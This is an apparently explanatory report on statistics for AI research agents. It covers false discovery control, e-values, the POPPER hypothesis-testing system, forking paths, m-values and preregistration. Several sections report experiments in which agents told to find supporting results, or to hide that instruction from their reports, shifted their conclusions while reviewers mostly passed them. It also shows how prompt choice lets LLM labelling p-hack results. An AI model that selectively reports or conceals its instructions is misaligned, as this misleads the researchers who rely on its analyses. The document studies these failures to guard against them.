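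Overfitting to benchmarks may also be rarer than the theory suggests. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, note that machine-learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting. They propose that successful methods can be described briefly, and a short description can hold little information about the quirks of a particular dataset. In their experiments, one agent searched for a good model, and a fresh agent tried to match its performance from a very short description. When the researchers deliberately caused overfitting, the fresh agent could no longer reproduce the results from a short description.

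This is reassuring for prediction but less so for testing hypotheses. A benchmark with thousands of examples can measure an accuracy of 90% well even if repeated use inflates it by half a point, but researchers often use a hypothesis test to find out whether an effect of about that size exists at all.

### Controlling the share of false discoveries

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which can be too strict for an agent screening hundreds of ideas. Researchers often care more about the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted hypotheses that are false. For example, if ten candidates go to a laboratory, one wasted experiment may be acceptable.

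The false discovery rate can be very different from the false positive rate. In the earlier example of a thousand proposals tested on ten donors each, only about 1% of the false hypotheses passed, but eleven of the fifteen accepted hypotheses were false, so the false discovery rate was about 73%.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × α/m, where m is the number of hypotheses and α is the permitted share of false discoveries. The analyst then accepts the first k hypotheses. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

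No correction can make up for a lack of data. With ten donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,024. For a thousand tests, Bonferroni would require a p-value of 0.00005 or less, so no hypothesis could pass. Benjamini–Hochberg would need at least twenty hypotheses with a fall in all ten donors, and that example would have only about two.

An agent often has to decide about one hypothesis before it has thought of the next. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) describes this as online testing, in which hypotheses arrive in an endless stream. Sargsyan's system uses an online method called LORD, which treats permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of the budget and each discovery earns some back. The threshold for test t is

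αₜ = γₜW₀ + (α − W₀) × (sum of γₜ₋ₛ over the times s of earlier discoveries)

Here W₀ is the starting budget, and the γ values shrink and add up to 1. In Sargsyan's example, α is 0.05 and W₀ is 0.005, so the first threshold is 0.00027. The first hypothesis passes with a p-value of 0.00009, which raises the next threshold to 0.0025. The second hypothesis has a p-value of 0.048, which would have passed at a threshold of 0.05 but fails at 0.0025.

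Sargsyan simulated streams of 2,000 hypotheses, of which 200 were true. Testing each at the 0.05 level found about 128 of the true ones (64%) but also produced about 90 false discoveries, 41% of the total. With LORD, only 1.1% of discoveries were false, but it found only about 58 of the true hypotheses (29%). LORD was much stricter here than the 5% target for false discoveries required, and a less cautious method could probably have found some of the true hypotheses it missed.

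These methods also depend on valid p-values. Sargsyan tested five proposed improvements to a wine classifier using a common but unsuitable test that treated overlapping parts of the data as independent. Three improvements had p-values below 0.0001 and passed even LORD's thresholds. With a valid test on separate held-out data, the p-values ranged from 0.125 to 1.0 and none passed. According to Sargsyan, at least one of those improvements is real, so the valid test missed it because there was too little data. On a larger artificial dataset, the same procedure found all three real improvements and rejected both false ones.

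### Evidence that multiplies

An analyst who checks a p-value repeatedly as data arrive, and stops when it falls below 0.05, will have a false positive rate above 5%. With five equally spaced checks, the rate is about 14%. Agents face the same problem when they keep designing tests until one gives a clear result.

An e-value avoids this problem. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. You can think of it as the payout from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet does not make money on average, so a large payout is evidence against the null hypothesis. The payout from one test can become the stake for the next, which is why e-values from successive tests multiply.

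The chance that a fair bet ever turns one dollar into ten is at most one in ten. More generally, if the null hypothesis is true, the running product ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) states that a researcher can therefore check the product as often as they like and reject the null hypothesis the first time it reaches 1/α.

A simple formula turns a p-value into an e-value:

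e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1

If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of e is exactly 1. With κ = 0.5, e is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 1 gives 0.5, 0.25 gives 1, 0.05 gives 2.2 and 0.01 gives 5. To reach 10 in a single test, the p-value has to be 0.0025 or lower, whereas an ordinary test with a 10% false positive rate only requires 0.1 or lower. The test has less power because it allows researchers to continue or stop at any time.

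### How POPPER tests a hypothesis

POPPER, the system that tested whether ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, bases its whole procedure on this formula. First, a design agent receives the hypothesis, descriptions of the available tables, and the earlier tests with their p-values. The descriptions include column names but no summary statistics or full tables. The agent proposes something that should follow from the hypothesis, along with a null hypothesis and a test, then criticises and revises its proposal.

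Next, a relevance checker (another language model call) scores the proposed test from 0.1 to 1.0. If the score is too low, the design agent proposes another. An execution agent then writes and runs Python code, fixes errors and returns a p-value. POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, up to a fixed number of tests.

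Huang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate is at most α under three assumptions:

1. **Implication.** Every derived test meets the condition H₀ ⟹ h₀ described earlier.
2. **Sequential information.** The agents' training is independent of the data, and each e-value averages at most 1 under its null hypothesis, whatever the earlier data showed.
3. **Optional stopping.** The decision to stop depends only on data that POPPER has already used.

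The ZAP70 run used α = 0.1, so the product had to reach 10. The paper does not give κ alongside its results for this run, but κ = 0.5 reproduces them:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product | Product in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact between proteins | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Correlation across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Inherited variants (failed) | none | 0.50, inferred | 1.33 | none |
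| Rare variants | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 | 30.78 |

The final figures match, apart from rounding, only if the failed test is counted as 0.5, as if it had returned a p-value of 1. The published algorithm appears to skip failed tests, which would give a product of 61.5. Counting a failure as 0.5 is more cautious, but both products are well above 10.

T cell content alone could produce the tissue correlation, so the correlation may not belong in the product. If it is left out, the choice of how to handle the failed test matters more. The product is then 11.5 if the failed test is skipped and 5.8 if it counts as 0.5, so ZAP70 would pass only if the test is skipped.

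### Error rates and power

Huang and colleagues evaluated POPPER on 86 hypotheses from DiscoveryBench and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate the immune signals interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They created negative controls by shuffling the columns of each dataset. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set a target false positive rate of 10%, and averaged the results over five runs. POPPER could run up to three tests per hypothesis on DiscoveryBench and up to five on the gene hypotheses.

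| Method (all figures in %) | False positives: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | Power: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 59.1 |
| Without the relevance checker | 13.4 | 34.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 89.7 | 71.7 |
| Code written without the step-by-step loop | 14.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 54.4 | 52.6 | 45.0 |
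| Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31.1 | 26.4 | 17.3 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 65.0 |
| Model estimates the evidence itself | 15.2 | 1.6 | 18.0 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 35.7 |
| Ordinary coding agent | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

POPPER's false positive rate on DiscoveryBench is slightly above the target, although by less than the variation between runs. Removing the relevance checker roughly quadrupled false positives on the interleukin-2 set, so much of the error control depends on a language model's judgment. Fisher's method of combining p-values assumes that the tests are independent and that the decision to stop testing doesn't depend on the results. POPPER violates at least the second assumption, so using Fisher's method with it produces more false positives. The ordinary coding agent made few false positives on the gene sets mainly because it accepted almost no hypotheses.

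The choice of model also mattered. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false positive rate on the interleukin-2 set was 78%. With o1 it was 3.1%, but power fell to 33.6%. These are all 2024 models, and newer ones should do better, but the mathematics limits false positives only if the model computes valid p-values. With the faulty join that counts every patient four times, a single test of a drug with no effect would reach an e-value of 10 about 13% of the time instead of 0.25%.

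In the review of failed runs mentioned earlier, the agent most often misinterpreted a p-value or overlooked something that made it invalid (35.9% of runs). It failed to find an effective test in 28.1%, implemented the test incorrectly in 8.6%, and could not find the relevant data in 7.0%. There was one case of invented content and no sign of p-hacking. The model o1 assigned the causes, and people agreed with 93.3% of the labels they checked.

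POPPER also performed about as well as nine human experts on the interleukin-2 hypotheses, and finished 9.7 times faster. Most of the experts were computational biologists who had a PhD or were working towards one, and each took two of the 18 tasks. They could use the internet for help with code and statistics but could not look up the hypothesis. POPPER ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests as they did and wrote 3.6 times as much code. The difference in speed is convincing, but the comparison of accuracy is very weak because only nine of the tasks involved real effects. Finding five of those nine would be compatible with a true power anywhere from 21% to 86%.

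### Where the guarantee can fail

POPPER's proof requires the agents' training to be independent of the data, which is unlikely for public datasets. The gene tables POPPER uses include GTEx and the GWAS Catalog, which biologists have discussed in many papers. The design agent has no access to the values in these tables, but it may have learned in training which associations researchers found in them.

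If a model has memorized the strongest of twenty chance associations in a dataset and proposes testing it on the same dataset, the average e-value would be about 4 instead of 1. Three such tests on separate datasets would give an average product of about 64. The negative controls cannot detect this problem, because shuffling the columns destroys the memorized associations. Memorization alone did not produce the right answers, since the ordinary coding agent used the same model and had almost no power on the gene sets. A safer test would use private records or data collected after the model's training ended.

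Repeated tests on the same rows are also a problem in theory, because the second e-value may no longer average 1 once the first is known. In practice, the formula is quite conservative. If all five of POPPER's tests were exact copies, a p-value of 0.0995 would bring the combined e-value to 10, so the false positive rate would still be just under 10%. With ten copies, it would be 16%. Moderate overlap between a few tests is therefore much less worrying than choosing tests from memory.

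The problem of tests that don't follow from the main hypothesis is harder to dismiss. The relevance checker is instructed to judge how strongly a test bears on the hypothesis and whether it has predictive value, but not whether the test's null hypothesis must be true whenever the main null hypothesis is. Three of the researchers scored 90 proposed tests using the same instructions and rated 77% as strongly relevant, compared with about 85% for the checker. The correlation between the researchers' scores and the checker's was 0.55.

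Shuffling the data also removes correlations like the one across tissues, so a test that mistakes correlation for regulation will usually find nothing in the shuffled data. The measured rates of 8% to 10% therefore probably understate how often POPPER would accept a false hypothesis on real data.

POPPER's guarantee on the false positive rate covers one hypothesis at a time, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. If POPPER tested a thousand hypotheses of which ten were true, with a false positive rate of 10% and power of 60%, it would accept about six true hypotheses and 99 false ones. About 94% of its discoveries would then be wrong, even though every test met the guarantee.

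### From one hypothesis to ten

Because POPPER ends with an e-value for each hypothesis, a researcher can apply a version of Benjamini–Hochberg called e-BH. It ranks the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

k × (kth largest e-value) / K ≥ 1/α

where K is the number of hypotheses. It accepts the top k and keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, even if the e-values depend on one another in complicated ways. That is useful for an agent whose hypotheses all concern the same patients.

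Suppose ten hypotheses have e-values of 120, 60 and 30, and seven values below 5. With α = 0.1, the kth largest e-value has to be at least 100/k:

| Rank k | e-value | Required | Meets the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | No |
| 4 to 10 | below 5 | 25 falling to 10 | No |

e-BH accepts two hypotheses. Testing each one separately against 1/α = 10 would have accepted three, and Bonferroni, which requires 100, would have accepted one. If the third hypothesis had been ZAP70, its score of 30.78 would have just missed the cutoff. A score of 61.5, with the failed test skipped, would have passed. A detail that made no difference for a single hypothesis can therefore decide the outcome for one of ten.

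Huang and colleagues proposed e-BH for this purpose but did not test it. Madras, Wang and colleagues came close to testing it in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (November 2026). Their hypotheses concern the behaviour of AI models, such as that a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They turn p-values into e-values with the same formula as POPPER, then apply e-BH across all the hypotheses.

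Existing methods, in which a language model simply judged which patterns were real, had false discovery rates of 40% or more. Using e-BH with a target of 10% lowered the rates to around 10%, although they stayed above it on some tasks. It also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%. The researchers didn't know which discoveries were true, so they estimated this by repeating each test with 100 new queries.

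Part of the loss occurs because e-BH requires a limit on the number of hypotheses to be set before testing starts. If the researcher in the example had allowed for 50 hypotheses and tested only ten, the top-ranked e-value would have needed to reach 500, and none of the ten would have passed. The new method, DISCO, sets K to the number of hypotheses tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it limits what the agent can learn while choosing what to test next. In its standard form, the agent sees only which of a few broad ranges each e-value falls in. Testing stops for a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds of queries. DISCO made more true discoveries than the comparable methods while keeping the false discovery rate under control.

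Unlike most scientists, Madras and colleagues can get fresh data whenever they need it by querying a model again, so each new test can use answers that no earlier decision depended on. But the hospitals' discharge records for 2023–2025 are fixed. Once an agent has searched all of them, it has to wait for new patients before it can test its next idea about drug X on unused data.

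## Reporting one analysis out of many defensible ones

Even if the hospitals wait for new patients and test a single hypothesis, that drug X reduces readmissions, they can still get a misleading answer because there are many reasonable ways to test it. Without a specification, an analyst could drop patients whose `discharge_meds` is blank or treat them as untreated. The analyst could count patients who die at home as not readmitted, count them as failures, or exclude them. The analyst could also start the 30 days on the day of discharge or the day after, keep or exclude earlier users of the drug, adjust by subgroup, regression or matching, and enter kidney function as bands or as an exact value. These six choices alone allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 144 analyses.

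Statisticians call such choices forking paths. These choices make p-hacking possible even with one hypothesis, because an analyst can try several paths and report whichever gives a significant result. Suppose the drug has no effect on readmissions, and an analyst tries ten of the 144 analyses, any two of which have results with a correlation of 0.8. At least one of the ten will show a significant fall in readmissions about 9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single analysis.

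An honest analyst who runs only one analysis can have the same problem. After noticing that many readmitted patients have blank records, the analyst may decide to drop them, but might have kept them if the data had looked different. Corrections for testing many hypotheses do not help a reader here, because the paper reports only one hypothesis and one test.

### People given the same data

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

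A larger study gave 73 teams survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions, so teams with similar results could reach different conclusions.

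The researchers' own views may have played a part. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, use Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of the same study to compare 42 teams with opposing views. Teams labelled anti-immigration tended to find that immigration lowers support for welfare, while teams labelled pro-immigration tended to find that it raises support. The two groups' average estimates differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population.

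The labels are imprecise, because a team counted as anti-immigration if it expected the hypothesis to be true, which someone can do without opposing immigration. Alizadeh and colleagues instead grouped the teams by their views on immigration policy. The anti-immigration teams again had somewhat lower estimates than the neutral ones, but two of the 24 teams in each group concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Nobody assigned the teams their views, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Researchers can assign a view to an agent, as they did in three experiments in 2026.

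### Telling an agent what to believe

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* reports 4,946 runs with four models on three questions. One used the red-card data, another used a randomised trial of AI help for programmers, and the third was whether television news is related to how closely Americans' policy positions match their ideology. Each agent received one of five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for supporting results, and the stronger one also told it to hide this instruction from its report.

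A second model read the full transcript of each run and passed 67% of them. Agents told to search hard for support were more likely than sceptical agents to conclude that the hypothesis was supported, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 on the programming trial. Most of that difference came from the instruction to search, since agents that merely believed or doubted the hypothesis differed only modestly.

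Miao and colleagues gave agents a belief but did not tell them to find support for it. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions about immigration, coffee, social media and gut bacteria. For each question, they gave 20 agents one view and 20 the opposing view. Every agent ran ten rounds of ten analyses and then chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the two groups' reported estimates differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between the human teams. The gap in statistical significance was 5.7 standard errors, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

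They then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The opposing agents still reached opposing results, with a gap of 0.008, about 40% of the original gap.

The agents' records show that both groups got nearly the same results in the first round. When simple regressions gave a small negative effect, an anti-immigration agent took this as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and added controls for them. The gap between the groups widened over the ten rounds and again when each agent chose its final result.

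Reviewers found little wrong with the chosen analyses. GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and at least two of three human reviewers passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers agreed only weakly, and they saw a summary of the final analysis but not the 99 others. In *Many AI Analysts*, the auditor could see the search, and it rejected more than half of the runs in which the analyst was told to look for support and less than a quarter of the rest.

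Alizadeh and colleagues studied the immigration question again with two newer agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Each ran 20 times with neutral instructions, 20 times with an anti-immigration belief, and 20 times with an instruction to choose the results that best fit the hypothesis. The belief left the average estimates almost unchanged, and the small rise in favourable verdicts could easily be chance. The instruction to choose fitting results raised Claude Code's favourable verdicts from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error.

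| | *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Result the agent reports | Its own main estimate | One chosen from 100 | All its estimates and a verdict |
| Effect of belief alone | Modest | Opposing results | None clearly detected |
| Effect of telling the agent to find support | 34 to 66 points more support | Not tested | Claude Code 2 to 18 of 20, Codex 3 to 5 of 20 |

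The experiments consistently show that an explicit request for support can change an agent's conclusion, although Codex barely responded to it. Their results differ on the effect of belief, and the design used by Miao and colleagues probably explains much of the difference. Their instructions reminded the agent of its perspective in every round and told it to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible. The agent also had to run 100 analyses and report just one. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the analyses that an agent ran, so any selection by the agent would have less effect on their results. No experiment varied these features separately, so this explanation is a guess.

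### A rule that the agent can ignore

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict to missing decision rules. With neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. When it was told to find supportive results, only eight of 20 plans included one. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in a favourable verdict.

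Of the 20 runs, 18 were favourable, including at least six of the eight that had a rule in the plan. Having a rule therefore seems to have offered little protection. Only two of the final conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten under neutral instructions. In one run, the main test was not significant, and the analysis switched to counting how many effects were in the predicted direction.

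The drug X program is safer because its last lines calculate the verdict from the confidence interval. An agent could still write a misleading summary, but a reader could compare it with the program's printed verdict.

### The m-value

If many analyses are defensible, a reader would like to know whether the reported one is typical. Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, short for multiverse value. Whereas a p-value concerns other data that chance could have produced, an m-value compares the result with those that other analyses give on the same dataset:

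m = 2 × min{ Pr[T(A) ≤ t₀], Pr[T(A) ≥ t₀] }

t₀ is the reported result, A is an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, and T(A) is the result it gives. m is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one and the share with a result at least as high. If 10 of 1,000 analyses give a result at least as low as the reported one, m is 0.02.

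People rarely record the analyses they try and discard, so Miao and colleagues have agents generate them, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with a pro-immigration view, 20 with an anti-immigration view and 20 with no stated view. Each agent ran 100 analyses, and the software saved them all. AI reviewers then repaired or rejected the faulty ones, leaving 4,392 of about 6,000.

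Miao and colleagues compared the results as z-values (each estimate divided by its standard error). The middle 95% of the agents' analyses ran from −5.3 to 2.9, and any result outside that range has an m-value below 0.05. One human team reported a z-value of −12.2, for which m is 0.03, so about 66 of the 4,392 analyses gave a result that low. A z-value of −4 would have a p-value of 0.00006 and still fall inside the range. An analyst could therefore easily get a tiny p-value for this question by choosing which analysis to run.

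The whole set cost about $100, or $1.68 per agent, much less than recruiting dozens of research teams would. Researchers can reuse it for every published claim about the same question and data.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results from the 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' set, 5% of the results would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 17% for the agents. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

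Some of the extreme results may come from poor standard errors rather than bias. The survey has about 150,000 respondents, but everyone in a country in a given year shares the same immigration figure. A test that treats the respondents as independent will give very large z-values, for the same reason that ignoring wards did in the drug X example. The agents' analyses went through a step that repaired such errors, but Miao and colleagues describe no such step for the human results.

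### A rare analysis may be the best one

An m-value depends on which analyses the agents generate. In the earlier example, drug X does nothing, but doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with mild heart failure. Suppose agents run 1,000 analyses, only 20 of them adjust for severity, and the other 980 find that the drug works. An analyst who adjusts for severity finds no effect. That result is higher than at least 980 of the others, so its m-value is at most 0.04 and it looks suspicious, while the 980 wrong results look typical. If someone had told the agents that severity matters and half the analyses had adjusted for it, the same result would have an m-value of about 0.5.

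A large m-value also does not prove that a result is right. If the hospital records did not include severity, every analysis would have the same confounding and show the same false benefit.

Miao and colleagues checked whether the choice of agent matters by rebuilding the set with Codex and GPT-5.4. The human results ranked in nearly the same order with both sets (correlation 0.93), and the sets agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the results. That 93% is less impressive than it sounds, because a method that never put m below 0.05 would have agreed with the original set 86.5% of the time. Agreement between the two agents also shows only that they try similar analyses. About a fifth of the human results came from types of statistical model that the agents never used.

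Some of the spread arises because the analyses answer different questions. Analyses that measured immigration as the share of residents born abroad mostly found that it lowers support for welfare, while those that measured new arrivals more often found that it raises support. Both could be true, just as drug X could reduce the number of patients who return but raise the total number of returns. But fixing the measure in advance did not remove the gap between opposing agents, so different questions explain only part of it.

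A small m-value is most useful as a reason to find out which choice makes the result unusual. An expert can then judge whether that choice is a mistake or an improvement.

### Publishing every specification

*Many AI Analysts* recommends that researchers publish the results of many specifications alongside the main one, and publish their prompts as they would their code. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) object that researchers can also choose which specifications to include. A team could publish 50 analyses that all agree after leaving out the ones that disagreed.

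One answer is to have someone else set the list of analysis choices before any results exist. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, did this for 324 papers that study natural experiments, which are events such as a new state law that affect some firms and not others. Agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt the data and listed the choices behind each paper's main result. The median paper had 26 choices and 215 options.

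A separate agent rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and built a grid from the four to eight choices it considered most important. Another agent ran the analyses, 62,409 in all, only after the grid was built. For papers that reported an effect in a particular direction, an average of 25% of the analyses found the same direction with a p-value below 0.10, and 68% found the same direction regardless of p-value. The published effects therefore lost significance more often than they changed sign.

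In 16% of the papers, a single choice decided the result, meaning the claim held in at least half of the analyses with one option and in no more than 10% with another. For one paper, about a law that states adopted in different years, Gao and Xiao used three methods designed for that situation. The claim held in every analysis with one method, in 81% with another and in 2% with the third.

These numbers do not mean that three-quarters of the findings are false. If an effect is real but each analysis has only 25% power to detect it, about 25% of the analyses will be significant. The agents also had to rebuild the data for most papers, and they reproduced only 42% of the main estimates. For papers they could reproduce, an average of 41% of the analyses supported the claim, compared with 14% for the rest. The 41% is a better measure of how much the findings depend on analysis choices, although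 the papers they could reproduce may have had stronger effects.

Conventional robustness tables change one choice at a time, so they tend to look more reassuring than a full grid of analyses. Gao and Xiao could identify the original analysis in their grid for some of the reproduced papers. For those papers, the original analysis supported the claim 81% of the time under Gao and Xiao's standard errors, which were often stricter. Support fell to 64% with one choice changed and to 47% with three or more changed.

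Gao and Xiao's grids have the same weakness as the m-value, because an agent decided which options were defensible. The agent excluded at least one of the original researchers' own choices in 259 of the 324 papers. Restoring those choices raised the average support in those papers only from 23% to 26%. Gao and Xiao ran each paper only once, so nobody knows how different the grid would be if another agent had built it.

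Readers given only the specifications would also have missed the change in Claude Code's verdicts, because its estimates hardly moved. They would have seen it immediately from the prompt. Software should save prompts automatically, because a researcher who asks an agent to find support for a hypothesis has a reason to leave that request out of the report.

### Preregistering when the data already exist

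Preregistration takes analysis choices away from the researcher instead of displaying them. A public registry would record the date of the hospitals' specification, and the hospitals would have to explain any departure from it. Thomas and colleagues point out that this protection depends on the data not yet existing.

Agents make that condition much more important. The hospitals' discharge records for 2023–2025 are already on a server. At the prices that Miao and colleagues paid, someone could run 100 analyses for less than two dollars, pick the most favourable and register it as the plan the same afternoon. The registry's date would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the plan was chosen before the results were known. Registration still works if the plan applies to patients who have not yet been discharged, or if a program outside the researchers' control withholds the readmission data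 until they have registered the plan.

Preregistration offers even less protection when a language model produces the study's data, because anyone can run the model again at any time. A researcher can complete the whole study, adjust the prompt until the result is significant, and only then register that prompt.

### When a model labels the data

Many studies now use a language model to turn text into data, for example by reading a discharge note and recording whether the patient had an emergency readmission. Labelling errors can create an apparent effect even if the model is very accurate overall. Suppose a study compares 1,000 patients who took a drug with 1,000 who did not, and 180 in each group are readmitted, so the drug has no effect. The model's only errors are to miss 45 of the readmissions among treated patients, perhaps because their notes use a different template. Its accuracy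 is almost 98%, but the readmission rate now appears to be 13.5% for treated patients and 18% for untreated patients, with a p-value of 0.006.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labelling errors change a conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and collected 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with both the models' labels and human labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. The best models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. These error rates average the rate of false positives and the rate of missed or reversed effects.

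These models date from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and current ones should make fewer mistakes. Some of the errors are less serious than they sound. For example, a conclusion counts as wrong if the p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels, and error rates approached 70% for hypotheses near the 0.05 threshold.

Deliberate p-hacking was easy. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant effect under human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. The researchers tried 18 models with at least five prompts each, so a dishonest analyst would have at least 90 attempts. On average, prompt wording explained very little of the error rate, which suggests that careful prompt writing will not solve the problem.

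Human labels helped more. Using 100 of them and no model labels kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30–40% when Baumann and colleagues combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but could raise the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. In the drug X example, a person who read 200 notes from each group would find that the model had missed about nine of 36 readmissions among treated patients and none among the others. That comparison between groups is more informative than any overall accuracy figure.

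### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas and colleagues suggest a way to make preregistration work when a model produces the data. The researcher develops the prompts on current models, then registers them along with the settings, the statistical test and a precise rule for which future models are eligible. The confirmatory study uses the first eligible model released after registration, so the researcher cannot have adjusted the prompts to suit it.

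They tested this on two questions with known answers. The first was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they assumed was none. The second was which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, which should be the second day about half the time. They ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

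Seventeen of the 23 hacks on the reviews failed on the next model, as did 32 of the 44 on the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also registered their own experiment on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

The diary experiment shows that small, lucky deviations rarely last, but it is much weaker evidence about a determined researcher who has found a prompt with a large and consistent bias. Flipping a coin for each of 100 pairs would give 53% or more about 31% of the time, so if the hacks were pure luck, about 69% would fail on the next attempt. In the experiment, 73% failed. Only two of the diary results reached 59%, which Thomas and colleagues give as the level needed for a p-value below 0.05.

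The median wait for a new model would have been only about ten days. Changing models also did little to hide real effects, since those that the researchers planted in the diary data were about as likely to reappear on the next model as on a second run of the same one. Waiting for a better model would not be enough alone, because four of the six models released after the registration still allowed at least one hack. A researcher could also register many prompts and report only the one that worked. Registries try to prevent this by blocking near-duplicate plans or eventually making every plan public.

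Registering a study for the next model protects only the parts that the model produces. Once the drug X program is written, a newer model that runs it on the same records will get the same number, so the hospitals would still need data from new patients.

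## Using the result to choose the next hypothesis

An agent that proposes the next hypothesis usually works from a record of earlier tests. If that record leaves out something important, later rounds can go wrong even when all their tests are sound.

### What the next round needs to know

Suppose the first analysis of drug X compared 820 treated patients with 820 untreated ones and found readmission rates of 14% and 18%. A useful record might look like this:

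| Item | Entry for drug X (invented) |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Drug X lowers the share of patients readmitted within 30 days |
| Estimate | A fall of 4.0 percentage points, 95% interval 0.5 to 7.5 |
| Status | Supported once, not yet tested on new patients |
| Other tests on these records | 14, with all their results |
| Failed runs | The analysis of deaths at home crashed twice and gave no result |
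| Tests not done | Patients over 85 with severe kidney disease, because all of them took the drug |
| Source | The script, the version of the data and the log |

The interval matters as much as the estimate. If the agent sees only "a fall of 4 points", it may plan a follow-up with about 1,300 patients per group, which gives 80% power to detect a fall of that size. If the true fall is 2 points, well inside the interval, the follow-up has only about 27% power, so it will probably find no significant effect, and the agent will wrongly record that it contradicts the first result. Detecting a 2-point fall would take about 5,500 patients per group. The true effect may well be smaller than the first estimate, because estimates that pass a significance test tend to be too large.

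Failed runs and missing tests need their own entries because a blank in the record could mean that nobody tried the test, that the code crashed, or that the test found nothing. The agent should run the test in the first case and repair the code in the second. It has evidence about the hypothesis only in the third case.

Linking each finding to its code shows which later findings depend on a mistake. *OpenScientist* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source agent that normally runs for ten rounds and saves its findings in a structured file after each one. In an early run on Alzheimer's blood tests, the agent read blank cells as zeros, so people who had never had a brain scan were counted as having a negative scan. This made every finding that used scan results suspect. The final report is also written from summaries instead of the data, which Roberts and colleagues say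 can compound errors.

### When a false positive becomes a premise

Suppose an agent tests 200 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, at the 0.05 level with 80% power. It accepts 16 true hypotheses and nine false ones, stores all 25 as facts, and derives ten follow-up hypotheses from each. If a follow-up can be true only when the finding behind it is true, 90 of the 250 follow-up tests are wasted because they test hypotheses derived from false findings.

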